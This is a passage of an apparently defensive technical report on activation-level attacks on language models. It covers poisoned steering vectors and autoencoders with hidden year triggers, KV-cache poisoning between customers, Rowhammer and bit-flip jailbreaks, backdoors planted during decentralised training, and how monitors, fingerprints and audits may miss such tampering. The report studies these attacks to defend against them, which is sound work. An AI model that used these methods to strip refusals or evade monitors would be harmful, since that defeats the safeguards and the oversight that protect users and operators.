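An attacker who expects this defence could try to make a vector that hardly overlaps with r. The researchers tested this on Llama with the lowercase style, their most successful case. When they limited the vector's cosine with r to 0.10, the success rate fell from 55% to 5.7%, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%. Even with a limit of 0.30, it reached only 8.3%. This is good evidence that the attack depended on that one direction, but weaker evidence about attackers in general, because the limited version still aimed at the same direction and only stopped earlier. An attacker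 who aimed at a different refusal direction might do better against a defender who removes only r.

### When only part of a dataset is bad

A dataset that many people contribute to may contain only a few bad examples. In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) corrupted different shares of 1,000-pair datasets, using three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, such as seeking power or wealth. Steering mostly withstood corruption of 10% to 20% of the examples but could change dramatically beyond that.

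The result depends on what the bad examples have in common. If somebody swaps the labels on a share p of the pairs, those pairs point the opposite way, and the expected vector is

(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

Swapping 20% of the labels leaves the vector's direction unchanged but shortens it to 60% of its original length, and swapping 40% shortens it to 20%. Anderson and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with the vector shrinking much more than it turned. A user can largely correct for the shrinkage by steering more strongly.

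Replacing the same share p of pairs with examples of a second behaviour, whose own vector is w, gives (1 − p)v + pw. At 20%, the result keeps four-fifths of the intended vector v and adds a fifth of w. Anderson and colleagues often saw the second behaviour increase, though not in some tests on the two larger models. They warn that nobody may notice the increase because the first behaviour still works. None of the six behaviours was refusal, so these percentages do not show how many bad examples it would take to weaken a model's safety training.

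The best defence tested was to replace the ordinary average with one that gives less weight to examples far from the centre. It undid most of the damage from random, mislabelled and opposing examples. It was less reliable when the second behaviour resembled the intended one, and in one such case it moved the vector closer to the unwanted behaviour. Several other methods for handling outliers did almost nothing.

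This defence assumes that most of the examples are sound. The near-synonym attack made about 120 substitutions across 40 texts, with a limit on the number in each, so it must have changed at least 24 of the texts. With most of the dataset shifted slightly in the same direction, there may be no outliers to find. Anderson and colleagues did not test their method on such an attack, but removing the refusal component looks like the better defence because it doesn't depend on how many texts the attacker changed.

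### An altered autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an activation. A user who wants to steer with features inserts the autoencoder into the running model, where the decoder's output replaces the original activation. Ahlers and colleagues showed that an attacker can change the decoder without touching the encoder or the language model. For any given activation, the user then sees the same features as before, but the model receives a different activation.

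The decoder multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. If the attacker changes these by ΔW and Δb, the activation passed to the next layer changes by

ΔW·z + Δb

The second term is an ordinary steering vector, the same for every token. The first term depends on which features are active, so the effect of an altered decoder can vary with the prompt's content, unlike that of a fixed vector.

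Ahlers and colleagues trained the decoders of publicly released autoencoders to make the model add a harmless line that prints "Hello World" to programs users asked for. They tested the altered autoencoders on 139 programming tasks at every layer of three models. With the unaltered autoencoders, the models never added the line.

In a second version, the line was supposed to appear only if the prompt gave the year as 2024, not 2023. The last two columns show how often the model behaved correctly for both years on the same task.

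| Model | Line appears, median layer (range) | Line runs, median layer | Year trigger works, median layer | Year trigger works, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% (84.2–98.6%) | 90.6% | 9.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 87.8% (66.9–95.0%) | 83.8% | 10.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.1% (50.4–97.8%) | 70.1% | 14.0% | 68.3% |

The always-on version worked at every layer, but the trigger was unreliable at most of them. On Gemma, the trigger worked at least 95% of the time at each of the first ten layers but only 7.9% of the time at the next. An attacker can test all the layers before release and publish only the autoencoders that work, so the best results are a better guide to the threat than the medians. However, Ahlers and colleagues trained each autoencoder only once and did not check the best ones on fresh tasks.

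Other components can carry triggers too. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a fixed steering vector that learned a conditional behaviour, although it generalised poorly. In *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026), Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues hid a vector and its trigger in the code that comes with a model. This made two models refuse ordinary questions about images 98.7% to 100% of the time.

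An altered autoencoder is useful to an attacker only if the victim keeps it running. On Gemma and Qwen, altering the decoder hardly changed the share of programs that worked. On Llama, inserting even the unaltered autoencoder cut that share from 67.6% to 20.1% at the median layer, and few people would accept a coding assistant that fails so often. The more plausible victim is a researcher or developer who inserts an autoencoder to study or adjust a model and accepts some loss of quality.

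Ahlers and colleagues propose two kinds of check but have tested neither. The first is to verify the file's origin using digital signatures, training records and comparison with a trusted copy. This would catch an altered copy of a well-known release, but a dishonest publisher's signature is no more useful than the certificate for a poisoned vector. The second is to compare the model's behavior with the autoencoder, without it, and with a trusted autoencoder instead, using many prompts and varying details that ought not to matter, such as dates and formatting. This could reveal a fault regardless of who published the file, but only if the tests include the trigger.

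### How common is sharing?

Many programs that hobbyists use support shared steering vectors. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, accepts them under the name "control vectors", and a 2026 release extended support to the remaining models. Users can make their own vectors with its companion tool, *cvector-generator*. Other programs have add-ons for this. To use *Creative Writing Control Vectors Integration for ExLlamaV2*, for example, users download another developer's vectors and put them in a folder beside the model.

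Few people appear to download any one set of vectors. *GLM-5-control-vectors*, by the Hugging Face user gghfez, can make GLM-5's stories more optimistic or nihilistic, among other things, and had 136 downloads in a month. A similar set, *gemma 3 control vectors*, had 308 in a month in 2025, and *Vivy1*, an experimental project that includes a vector for Gemma 4, had 11. The only much larger figure is an undated total of 246,637 in PromptLayer's *creative-writing-control-vectors-v3.0*, a third-party listing for a collection that covers many models. It is hard to know how many people that represents, because one person or automated system can download a file many times.

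These users may also be less careful than the victim in the poisoning study, who recomputes the vector and checks the texts. The description of the GLM-5 vectors gives sample stories and credits the developer whose method it follows, but it includes no certificate. An attacker who expects users not to check would not need to hide anything in a dataset.

Some people share vectors that are openly meant to remove refusals, so users know what they are installing. Suiche published one for DeepSeek-V4-Flash that takes up 478 kilobytes, compared with 166.9 gigabytes for an edited copy of the model. But Suiche also points out that llama.cpp's standard file format has no field for the operation a vector should perform. A program that doesn't recognise his additional labels would, without warning, add the vector instead of removing the component along it, producing the opposite of the intended effect.

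Autoencoders come from a wider range of publishers. Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for several Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, and encourages developers to use it to improve models as well as study them. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets users browse the features online. Ahlers and colleagues started their attack on Qwen from one of these autoencoders. Individuals also publish autoencoders, including *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, which covers all 64 layers of that model, and *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, whose publisher tested one feature by steering with it.

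*REINS-SAE* contains the autoencoders from a 2026 paper on using features to strengthen refusal. A harmful change to a file like this would affect a component that an operator had installed for safety. It is unknown whether the change could also overcome the model's own refusals, because Ahlers and colleagues tested only a harmless line of code.

No attack of this kind is publicly known outside research. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* describes steering-file sharing as still small compared with model sharing, which makes these files a less attractive target for now. The closest real case that Briglia and colleagues cite is the compromise of LiteLLM, a software package many developers use to connect programs to language models. It shows that attackers tamper with trusted AI tools, but it did not involve a steering vector or an autoencoder.

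## Can an attacker reach activations through the system that serves the model?

An attacker may be able to change a hosted model's activations through the memory and machines that many users share, without needing anyone to install a poisoned file. One such attack requires only an ordinary account. The others require a program on the same physical machine, an insider's privileges, or ownership of one of several machines that run the model together.

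### What the KV cache stores

For each token, an attention step computes three vectors from the token's activation: a query, a key and a value. Each attention head compares the newest token's query with the key of every token so far. The comparison gives each token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The head then adds up the values in those proportions:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the value of token i and aᵢ is its weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the server can keep them in the KV cache instead of reprocessing the whole text for every new token.

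Anyone who can change the cache can steer the model. If the stored value v₂ becomes v₂ + u, the head's output changes by a₂u, which is the steering formula with the attention weight a₂ as the strength. If a₂ is 0.3 and u is (−5, 0), the later token's activation shifts by (−1.5, 0), ignoring a matrix that the head's output then passes through. The same shift made the model comply in the two-dimensional example from the first section. Changing a key instead of a value changes the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token.

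Servers also save work by reusing data cached from earlier requests, under one of two rules. The stricter rule allows reuse only where a new request begins with the same text as an earlier one. If the server has processed passages A, B and C in that order, a request that starts with A and B can reuse the data for both, but a request that starts with B can reuse nothing. The looser rule allows reuse of the data for any passage whose words match, wherever it appears.

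The stricter rule can't change an answer, apart from rounding, because a token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so identical beginnings produce identical entries. The looser rule can change an answer. Beyond the first layer, B's keys and values also depend on the text that came before B, so a request that reuses them carries over traces of A. *HIJACKKV* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that reused keys typically differed from freshly computed ones by about 50%, and values by about 25%. A difference of 20% was enough to change a model's output.

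Engineers knew about this mismatch and treated it as a quality problem. They usually address it by recomputing 10% to 20% of the reused entries in the new context. Zhang and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker deliberately chooses the earlier text.

### An attack from an ordinary account

The attacker in their study can't directly read or change the cache. They pick a passage that other people are likely to use, such as a company's FAQ, and send it to the service with a short text of their own in front. The service stores the passage's keys and values, which the attacker's text has influenced. When another user's request contains the same passage, the service loads those stored keys and values. The victim's prompt contains none of the attacker's words, so a filter that checks prompts can't detect them there.

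This works only if the service reuses any matching passage and shares the cache between users. Sharing the cache is common, and according to Zhang and colleagues, the serving program vLLM does it by default. Reusing any matching passage is newer, but the commercial system LMCache already offers it.

The researchers tested the attack on three 8-billion-parameter models with four sets of general and medical questions. For each question, they chose a wrong answer in advance and prepared the attacker's text on a private copy of the same model. The altered passage usually made up 30% of the victim's request. The attack changed the model's answer in a single attempt 94% of the time on average, and it produced the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time.

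The second figure is the better measure of control, because reuse harms accuracy even without an attacker. On one set of questions, reuse alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73% to 58%. Optimising the text also mattered. In a comparison with simpler texts, the optimised text produced the chosen answer every time, while random text of the same length never did. A plain instruction to give the wrong answer worked 17.5% of the time, and a longer passage of false information worked 23.5% of the time.

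The effect fades but persists as the conversation continues. The chosen answer still appeared 55% of the time after about 1,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, and 47% of the time after about 2,000. When the altered passage made up only a tenth of the victim's text, the rate was 67%.

An attacker without a copy of the model has much less control. Texts prepared on Llama 3.1 8B changed Llama 3.3 70B's answer 75% of the time but produced the attacker's chosen answer only 37% of the time. On two smaller models, they changed the answer about 90% of the time and produced the chosen one about 13% of the time. Prompts prepared on a surrogate model also disrupt the target model more easily than they control it.

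These tests mainly concern wrong answers. A harmful reply has to overcome safety training, which doesn't teach a model to resist errors such as naming the wrong city. The researchers also corrupted code that models wrote for users, with 95.5% success, but they did not try to remove refusals. Their results show that one customer can change the activations behind another customer's reply, but not that the change could be strong or precise enough to defeat safety training.

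Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the altered entries reached the cache and stayed there until the victim's request arrived. On a real service, a very popular passage is probably in the cache already, and the attacker's version won't replace it. A rare passage is easy to insert, but few people will use it. The researchers therefore consider moderately shared material, such as internal documents and code files, the most practical target. They ran all their tests on their own machines, not on a commercial service.

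### What recomputing the cache achieves

Recomputing more of the reused passage weakens the attack only gradually. With 10% recomputed, the chosen answer appeared 89% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three ways of selecting which tokens to recompute. With half recomputed, it still appeared 39% of the time. One likely reason is that the altered entries around a recomputed token can still affect it through attention.

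The attack's success rate also depends on which tokens the server recomputes. When it recomputed the 20% that the user's question drew on most, the success rate was 49.5%, compared with 73% for a combination of two existing methods. Recomputing 80% cut the rate to about 12% with both approaches, but the overhead was roughly three and a half times that of recomputing 20%, which leaves little of the saving that reuse was meant to provide. An attacker who expects recomputation can also allow for it when preparing the text, which raised the success rate by up to 19 points. Two existing defences that discarded half of the cache helped less, lowering the success rate by 19 points, partly because the altered entries were among those the model paid most attention to.

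Zhang and colleagues advise recomputing the most influential cache entries and compressing the unimportant ones, so that most of the cache comes from the user's own request. They also advise refusing reuse whenever recomputed entries differ from the cached ones by more than a set limit. That limit will be hard to tune, because untampered entries also differ from fresh ones by about 50% in the keys and 25% in the values. A strict limit would reject most untampered entries, and a loose one would miss an attacker who keeps the difference within the normal range.

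A provider can avoid the problem more simply by processing each shared passage with no text before it and caching the result. The cached entries then can't depend on any customer's text. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack applies less to systems that work this way. These systems still lose some quality, because the entries also lack the context of the victim's request.

Returning to the stricter rule also closes this route, if the server correctly recognises an identical beginning. Servers usually compare hashes, which are short codes computed from the text, and two different texts can occasionally share a hash. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) exploited such collisions to make later requests reuse data that an attacker had prepared. Stronger hashes prevent this, as does salting, which mixes an extra value into each hash so that entries match only within one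 group of users. vLLM has since adopted countermeasures.

Sharing a cache also puts privacy at risk, even when every match is correct. A request whose text is already in the cache gets a faster reply, and *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) describes how an attacker can use these timing differences to infer other users' prompts. Giving each customer a separate cache stops both the leak and the poisoning, but the provider must process the same documents separately for each customer.

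### Overwriting the cache directly

An insider who can write to the cache can change it directly instead of through text. In *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, Ganesh, Iyer and Sankar Ananthan (2025) asked four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to explain how to make espresso. Partway through the reply, the researchers replaced the most recent part of the cache with entries from an explanation of the life cycle of stars.

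The topic changed in 64 of 324 settings, and only when the researchers overwrote every layer. They did this in about a third of the settings, so a full overwrite changed the topic roughly 60% of the time. Some replies turned to stars at once, some switched hundreds of tokens later, and some returned to coffee. In other settings the text became repetitive. Several replies that were mostly about stars still ended with a neat table about espresso, which suggests that the table was determined before the overwrite.

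In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, changing a quarter of the layers never changed the topic, whereas a steering vector at a single layer can remove refusals. However, they tried only the first and last quarters, and much of the successful steering in earlier sections used layers nearer the middle. Removing a refusal may also be easier than changing the subject of a long explanation, but they did not test refusal. They made all the changes in software, on models they controlled.

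This attacker needs to read and write the cache, either where the system stores it or as it moves between pieces of hardware. Someone with that access inside a company may have easier options, such as changing the prompt. Cache access matters more when a company keeps caches in a separate storage system, or moves them between protected and unprotected hardware, because an attacker could then reach the cache without reaching the model.

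### Redirecting the cache with a memory fault

In *BlockJack*, Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) changed the record of where the cache's contents are stored and left the contents alone. vLLM divides the cache into numbered blocks, typically of 16 tokens each, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. If one number in the table changes, the request reads somebody else's block. A change in the attacker's row can make a victim's private details appear in the attacker's reply, while a change in the victim's row makes the model answer the victim based on the attacker's text.

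The researchers changed the number with Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly reading neighbouring rows. The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same physical machine as the model, without permission to access the model's memory. Almost any change to the table sends a request to the wrong place, whereas random flips in a model's weights usually have no noticeable effect.

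Wang and colleagues ran 20 attempts of up to 90 minutes each on one desktop with DDR4 memory, which ran a 1-billion-parameter model on its CPU. Eight of ten attempts to alter the victim's reply succeeded, as did three of ten attempts to read the victim's text. An attempt counted as a success if an expected marker appeared in the reply.

Wang and colleagues used a special operating system module to put the table on a vulnerable piece of memory, and they paused the model while they flipped bits. A real attacker would have neither advantage. Without the module, the researchers placed the table there in 36 of 302 attempts, and each attempt took several minutes. The physical experiments therefore show that a real memory fault can redirect the cache, but not that an outsider could carry out the whole attack. The researchers did not attempt the attack on a graphics processor, where large models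 normally run, although others have shown Rowhammer on graphics memory.

They measured the harm separately by changing the table in software. In 248 medical scenarios based on real patients' messages, the victim described one set of symptoms and the attacker described a harmless version of the same complaint. After the change, a person with signs of a heart attack might read that stress or food was a likely cause. Between 5.2% and 41.1% of replies recommended less urgent care while still appearing to fit the question, depending on the model and on which of five language-model judges rated them. For the smallest Llama model, the rate was 5.2% with one judge and 31.9% with another.

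A redirected cache changes the model's input but not its tendency to refuse. The model gave poor advice because the input described mild symptoms, and its safety training still applied to that input. This is a serious attack on other users, but it is little help to someone who wants answers the model is trained to refuse.

The attack's success also depends on the state of the server. When the server has just started, the attacker can predict which block will hold the victim's text. A busy server eventually uses every block number at least once, and after that the researchers' prediction method fails. The attacker may then hit another user's request or nothing useful.

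vLLM and Sonar, a related serving program, responded with patches that keep a second record of each request's blocks and compare it with the table before every use. Both patches rejected all the corrupted entries in the researchers' tests, at some cost in speed. A separate copy of the serving program for each customer also works, because a wrong number can then lead only to the customer's own data.

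### Flipping bits in the weights

Neither of those measures protects the model's weights, which sit in the same kind of memory. An earlier attack called PrisonBreak removed refusals from several chat models by flipping no more than 25 chosen bits. According to Wang and colleagues, PrisonBreak demonstrated the flips physically on a graphics processor. The attack changes weights, not activations, but the altered weights affect every user's activations until the server reloads the model. It needs no new file and leaves the copy of the model on disk intact.

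PrisonBreak attacked models that store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number. This format has five exponent bits, and the highest is zero for any weight between −2 and 2. Flipping it to one multiplies an ordinary weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Many services save memory by storing weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. The stored numbers are scaled to fit a fixed range, so flipping a bit can hardly push a weight beyond the largest one in its group.

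Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested whether this protects a model. They knew the weights, searched for the most damaging bits and simulated every bit flip in software. The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench after 25 and 150 flips. Without flips, the rates were between 4% and 18%.

| Number format | Llama 3.2 3B (25 / 150 flips) | Llama 3 8B (25 / 150 flips) | Phi-4-mini (25 / 150 flips) |
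|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 86.8% / 84.9% | 79.2% / 93.1% | 91.8% / 86.8% |
| 8-bit floating point | 13.2% / 57.2% | 3.1% / 1.3% | 17.0% / 66.7% |
| 8-bit integer | 51.6% / 86.2% | 25.8% / 74.2% | 32.1% / 79.9% |
| 4-bit integer | 84.3% / 84.9% | 41.5% / 84.9% | 80.5% / 81.1% |

The attacker had to flip many more bits with the 8-bit formats, and 8-bit floating point was the most resistant. The 4-bit format also limits how far one flip can move a weight, but it gave two of the three models almost no protection, so that limit isn't the whole explanation. The search for good flips may have worked less well in some formats, in which case a stronger search could narrow the gap between them.

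The measured rate of harmful replies also depends on the judge. For Llama 3 8B in 8-bit floating point, one of the study's three judges labelled 59.7% of replies harmful before the researchers flipped anything, while the HarmBench judge labelled 3.8% harmful.

The protection also depends on when the flips happen. Zahran and colleagues removed refusals from two models in the 16-bit format, then converted the models. Converting to either 8-bit format left the attack's success rate almost unchanged, while converting to 4 bits lowered it by 24 to 45 points. An 8-bit format makes flips on a running server harder, but it doesn't repair a model that someone altered earlier.

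Most such attacks require the exact weights, because the attacker uses gradients to find which bits to flip. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows only the model's architecture and looks for sensitive bit positions in a public model of the same design. On models with 8-bit and 4-bit weights, flipping at most a few dozen bits, and sometimes only one, reduced multiple-choice scores to about the level of guessing and made the models' text incoherent.

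With access to test questions, the researchers could also make three models choose option C at least 90% of the time. They did not try to remove refusals, which is more delicate than breaking a model or forcing its answers to one letter. Their tests varied the task but not the weights, so the results are weak evidence about a victim whose private model differs from the public one. The paper reports no flips on real hardware.

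The attacker has to flip particular bits, but a given memory chip allows only certain flips in certain places. The results for 25 or 150 simulated flips assume that every chosen bit can be flipped. PrisonBreak's physical demonstration shows that an attack can succeed despite this limit, but each extra flip adds another way for it to fail. Error-correcting memory makes the attack harder still, though Wang and colleagues cite research that got past this protection, including on a graphics processor.

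### Models split across several owners' machines

Some projects let people pool their computers to train or run a model that none of them could handle alone. Each machine holds a few consecutive layers, receives activations from the machine before it and passes its results to the next. A participant in the middle never sees the prompt or the reply as text, but they have the weights of their own layers and can change every activation that passes through without having to cause a memory fault or exploit a cache.

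Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, studied such a participant during further training. They split a 1-billion-parameter Llama model into four equal parts and trained it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second part. Before this training, the attacker used their own copy of the model to work out how those layers had to change for the model to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger word appeared. During the shared training, the attacker added this change to their layers in small steps.

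The model learned finance about as well as it would have without the attack, so the usual measure of progress didn't reveal the attack. When harmful requests included the trigger, 6% of replies were safe, compared with 80% after the same training without an attack. The researchers then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but the trigger still worked on about 60% of them. When the attacker made the whole change at the start instead of gradually, the same safety training removed it.

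This attack alters the weights of one part of the model and does not change activations while the model runs. The attacker can leave the project once training ends, and the trigger stays in the finished model for everyone who uses it. The attacker needs to know the original model and which layers they will hold. Ersoy and colleagues argue that the original model is easy to identify, since projects of this kind can hardly keep it secret. But they tested only one small model, one training set and one position in the chain. If a larger model were split among more participants, each would hold a smaller share of the layers, and it is unknown how small that share could be for the attack to still work.

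A dishonest participant is also a threat after training, when the pooled machines answer users' requests. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that a single dishonest participant can disrupt the service for everyone. That finding is about whether users get an answer, not whether the model refuses. To weaken refusals, a participant could compute a refusal direction from a public copy of the model and steer activations along it in the layers they run. This might fail if those layers are too early in the model to affect refusal. Participants can also check one another's activations, but the checks must allow for small rounding differences between honest machines.

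### Which routes are easiest, and what closes them

The table puts the routes in order of the access they need, from an ordinary account to an insider's privileges.

| Route | Access needed | Luck needed | Serving choice that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning a shared passage | An ordinary account and a copy of the model, or a similar one | Moderate: the passage must be absent from the cache, and a victim must use it in time | Reuse only identical beginnings, process shared passages on their own, or give each customer a separate cache |
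| Holding part of a split model | Membership of the group that trains or runs it | Little | Keep every part on machines under one trusted owner |
| Redirecting the cache with a memory fault | An account and a program on the same machine | A great deal: the right flip, place, moment and block number | Check the table against a second record, or run a separate serving program for each customer |
| Flipping bits in the weights | A program on the same machine, and usually the exact weights | A great deal: several flips at exact positions | Keep other people's programs off the machine; error correction and 8-bit formats only make the attack harder |
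| Overwriting the cache | Permission to read and write stored or moving cache data | Little | Restrict that permission, and verify cache data that leaves the serving program |

Attackers with more access tend to need less luck. A stranger on the same machine needs far more than an insider who can write to the cache, who needs hardly any. The poisoned passage is the most worrying route for a service that meets its conditions, because it requires little access and only moderate luck. It is also the easiest to block, because the provider only has to stop using one time-saving technique. A participant in a split model has the strongest position of all once admitted, but most commercial services don't let strangers hold part of the model.

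Of these routes, only flipped weights and a dishonest participant in training have produced harmful answers that safety training should have prevented, and both change the model's weights. Attacks on the cache come closer to an activation attack as this report uses the term, but the studies above used them to change facts, topics and advice. If a company runs its model on its own machines, keeps customers' programs off them and gives each customer a separate cache, an outsider would first have to break in.

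## Can the tampering be kept hidden?

A trigger, such as a particular word in the prompt, switches hidden behaviour on. A fixed steering vector has no such trigger, because the software adds it whatever the prompt contains. Wang and Shu describe their vectors as "triggered" when the model runs, but they also write that arbitrary prompts can trigger them, so their attack is always on.

Ordinary testing finds an always-on change much more easily than one that waits for a trigger. Suppose that a share q of test prompts switches the change on, and that it then visibly alters a share s of the replies. The chance of seeing at least one altered reply in n tests is

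1 − (1 − q·s)ⁿ

An always-on change is active on every prompt, so if it alters half of the replies, ten tests will reveal it 99.9% of the time. If the same change is active only when the prompt contains a word that occurs in one prompt in 10,000, 1,000 tests will reveal it only about 5% of the time, unless the tester can guess the word.

A vector that removes refusals falls between these cases. It is always on, but its main effect appears only when somebody makes a harmful request, so harmless questions may not expose it, though a tester could easily guess to try a harmful one. Steering can also have a real trigger. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mentions an existing method that steers only when the prompt meets a condition. The condition has to work reliably, and the year trigger in Ahlers and colleagues' altered autoencoders did not at most layers.

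### The user who sees only text

Wang and Shu claim that activation attacks are stealthier than prompt attacks, but they do not test this. The claim is correct for a filter that checks prompts, since an activation attack adds nothing to the prompt. It is weaker for users of a hosted model. They can see neither a hidden instruction nor a steering vector, so they can judge only by the reply, and steering often damages replies more than an instruction does.

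*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 ways of making two Gemma 2 models express a chosen concept, scoring how clearly the concept came through and how much the model lost in fluency, knowledge, safety and other respects. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction without also doing more damage overall. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a coherence score of 49.3 under steering and about 88 with prompting. These results suggest that a host could often leave fewer traces with a hidden instruction than with a steering vector, although both studies were mainly about concepts and personalities, and removing a refusal may require a less disruptive change.

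Attackers are also limited in how strongly they can steer a model, because strong steering can make its replies incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), weak steering of Qwen3.5 27B left all 313 replies to harmful requests coherent, but only one was harmful. At two stronger settings, only 20% and 1% of replies were coherent, which users would quickly notice.

Steering can leave traces even in replies that read well. Adarsh and colleagues steered three models toward or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth, and had a language model compare the steered replies with unsteered ones on 15 features of style and argument. They found a statistically significant shift in 424 of 495 tests. Steered replies were more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphors. Perplexity, the fluency measure Wang and Shu used, mostly failed to detect these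 shifts. Adarsh and colleagues also showed that such traces can be reduced. Even without that reduction, a user has no unsteered reply to compare with and may not notice in one conversation a difference that is clear across hundreds of pairs.

A user with some technical skill can look for changes statistically. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test in which an ordinary customer sends chosen inputs and uses the replies to judge whether the model behind a service has changed. It considers changes such as fine-tuning and new system prompts, and steering should also be detectable if it shifts the replies enough. But if the provider steered the model from the start, the customer has no clean replies to compare with, unless the model is open and they can run it themselves.

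Such tests are harder because honest providers also alter replies, through sampling settings or default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch providers that secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Honest changes tend to shift every reply a little, while substitution produces a few replies that look very unusual for the advertised model. By this reasoning, always-on steering could pass for an honest change of settings, and steering applied to only a few requests might stand out more. In ordinary testing, always-on steering is the easier kind to catch.

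### The operator who tests behaviour

An operator can send the model any number of harmful requests and often has an untouched copy for comparison. This kind of testing would detect Wang and Shu's attack. Vicuna lost nearly all its refusals, so ten requests would probably be enough. The effect on Llama 2 was smaller, so ten might not be enough, but 100 almost certainly would be. In their test of toxic text, Llama 2 originally refused at least 76% of the prompts about each of the 13 minority groups. After the attack it refused at most 38% for any group, so testing with prompts about any one group should have revealed the tampering.

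False answers are harder to catch. With 50 questions, the sampling error on Llama 2's share of true and informative answers is about seven percentage points, so an operator could easily attribute the ten-point drop to chance.

Standard benchmarks cannot replace testing whether a model still refuses harmful requests. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B toward various character traits and found that declines in knowledge or fluency did not predict how much coherence declined. An operator who checked only knowledge and fluency scores could approve a model that had become incoherent or stopped refusing.

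It is also hard to know what else to test. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, across 67 behaviours and three models. Similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so an operator cannot reliably predict what a downloaded vector will change by comparing it with known directions. The study also presents a method that ranks likely side effects before anyone applies the vector, which could help an operator decide what to test first.

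These tests cover only the system as it was during testing, so they cannot detect a vector that somebody adds after launch or a shared cache entry that an attacker alters for one document.

### The auditor who inspects files

A steered model passes any check that compares its stored weights with the developer's release, so an auditor also has to inspect the vector, the code that adds it and the settings that turn it on. The vector may be tiny. For a single layer of Llama 3 8B, it has 4,096 numbers and takes up 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number.

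Wang and Shu propose checking a system for extra files, but many legitimate systems contain steering vectors, autoencoders or monitoring tools, so an extra file is a reason to investigate rather than proof of tampering. The auditor then has to judge what the file does, which can be hard because a poisoned vector may match the texts its publisher supplied, and a feature with a harmless label may still weaken refusals. Some attacks on the cache or memory change no files, so finding them requires checking the running model.

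### Checks on the activations themselves

The simplest such check monitors one direction. *SteeringFrames* (Bissenali, Kang and Gkioxari, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. The monitor raised an alarm when an activation along the direction fell outside its normal range, with a false-alarm rate of 5% on normal prompts. Shifting the model's behaviour along the monitored direction set off the alarm on 91% to 100% of prompts. Monitors on random directions had median detection rates of only 6% to 49%, so the operator needs a good idea of what the attacker wants to change. The test shifted behaviour through the model's input instead of an added vector, but the monitor measures the resulting activations in either case.

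The refusal direction is hard to monitor because harmful and harmless requests normally produce very different values along it. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, steering moves a harmful request from 3 to 1.5, which may be a normal value for a harmless one. Bissenali and colleagues found that an attack on refusal can make harmful requests almost indistinguishable from harmless ones to such a monitor.

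A verifier who has the prompt and a trusted copy of the model can avoid this problem by calculating what the activations ought to be. Complete activations take up too much storage, so researchers compress them. *TOPLOC* (2025) encodes the largest values and their positions, which reduces storage more than a thousandfold. *DiFR* (2025) uses random projections:

f = P·a and f̂ = P·â

Here a is the provider's activation, â is the verifier's, and P is a random matrix that both parties use to turn a long vector into a short fingerprint. In two dimensions, P might be the single row (0.6, 0.8). The expected activation (3, 1) gives a fingerprint of 2.6, while the steered activation (1.5, 1) gives 1.7. Real systems also have to allow for rounding differences.

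TOPLOC is meant to reveal undisclosed changes to a served model, including a hidden system prompt. Steering an intermediate layer should also alter the later activations that TOPLOC checks. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a malicious provider can still pass checks based on activation fingerprints. One version of DiFR checks only the tokens, testing whether the model, run as claimed, would have produced them. This might expose a steered reply that contains words the unsteered model would almost never produce.

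Recomputing everything is expensive when many people pool their machines to train a model. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, instead place trusted verifier machines between consecutive groups of layers. Several workers hold copies of the same layers and process different data. The verifier keeps a running average of their activations:

m(new) = β·m(old) + (1 − β)·(average of the workers' current activations)

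With β set to 0.9, the current step contributes one-tenth of the new average. The verifier compares each worker's output with the previous average in four ways and flags a worker that deviates more than is normal for recent steps. It bans a worker after five violations, or immediately if the deviation is extreme. It applies the same checks to the gradients that pass backwards between layers.

The researchers report F1, which combines the share of flagged workers who really were malicious (precision) with the share of malicious workers who were caught (recall):

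F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

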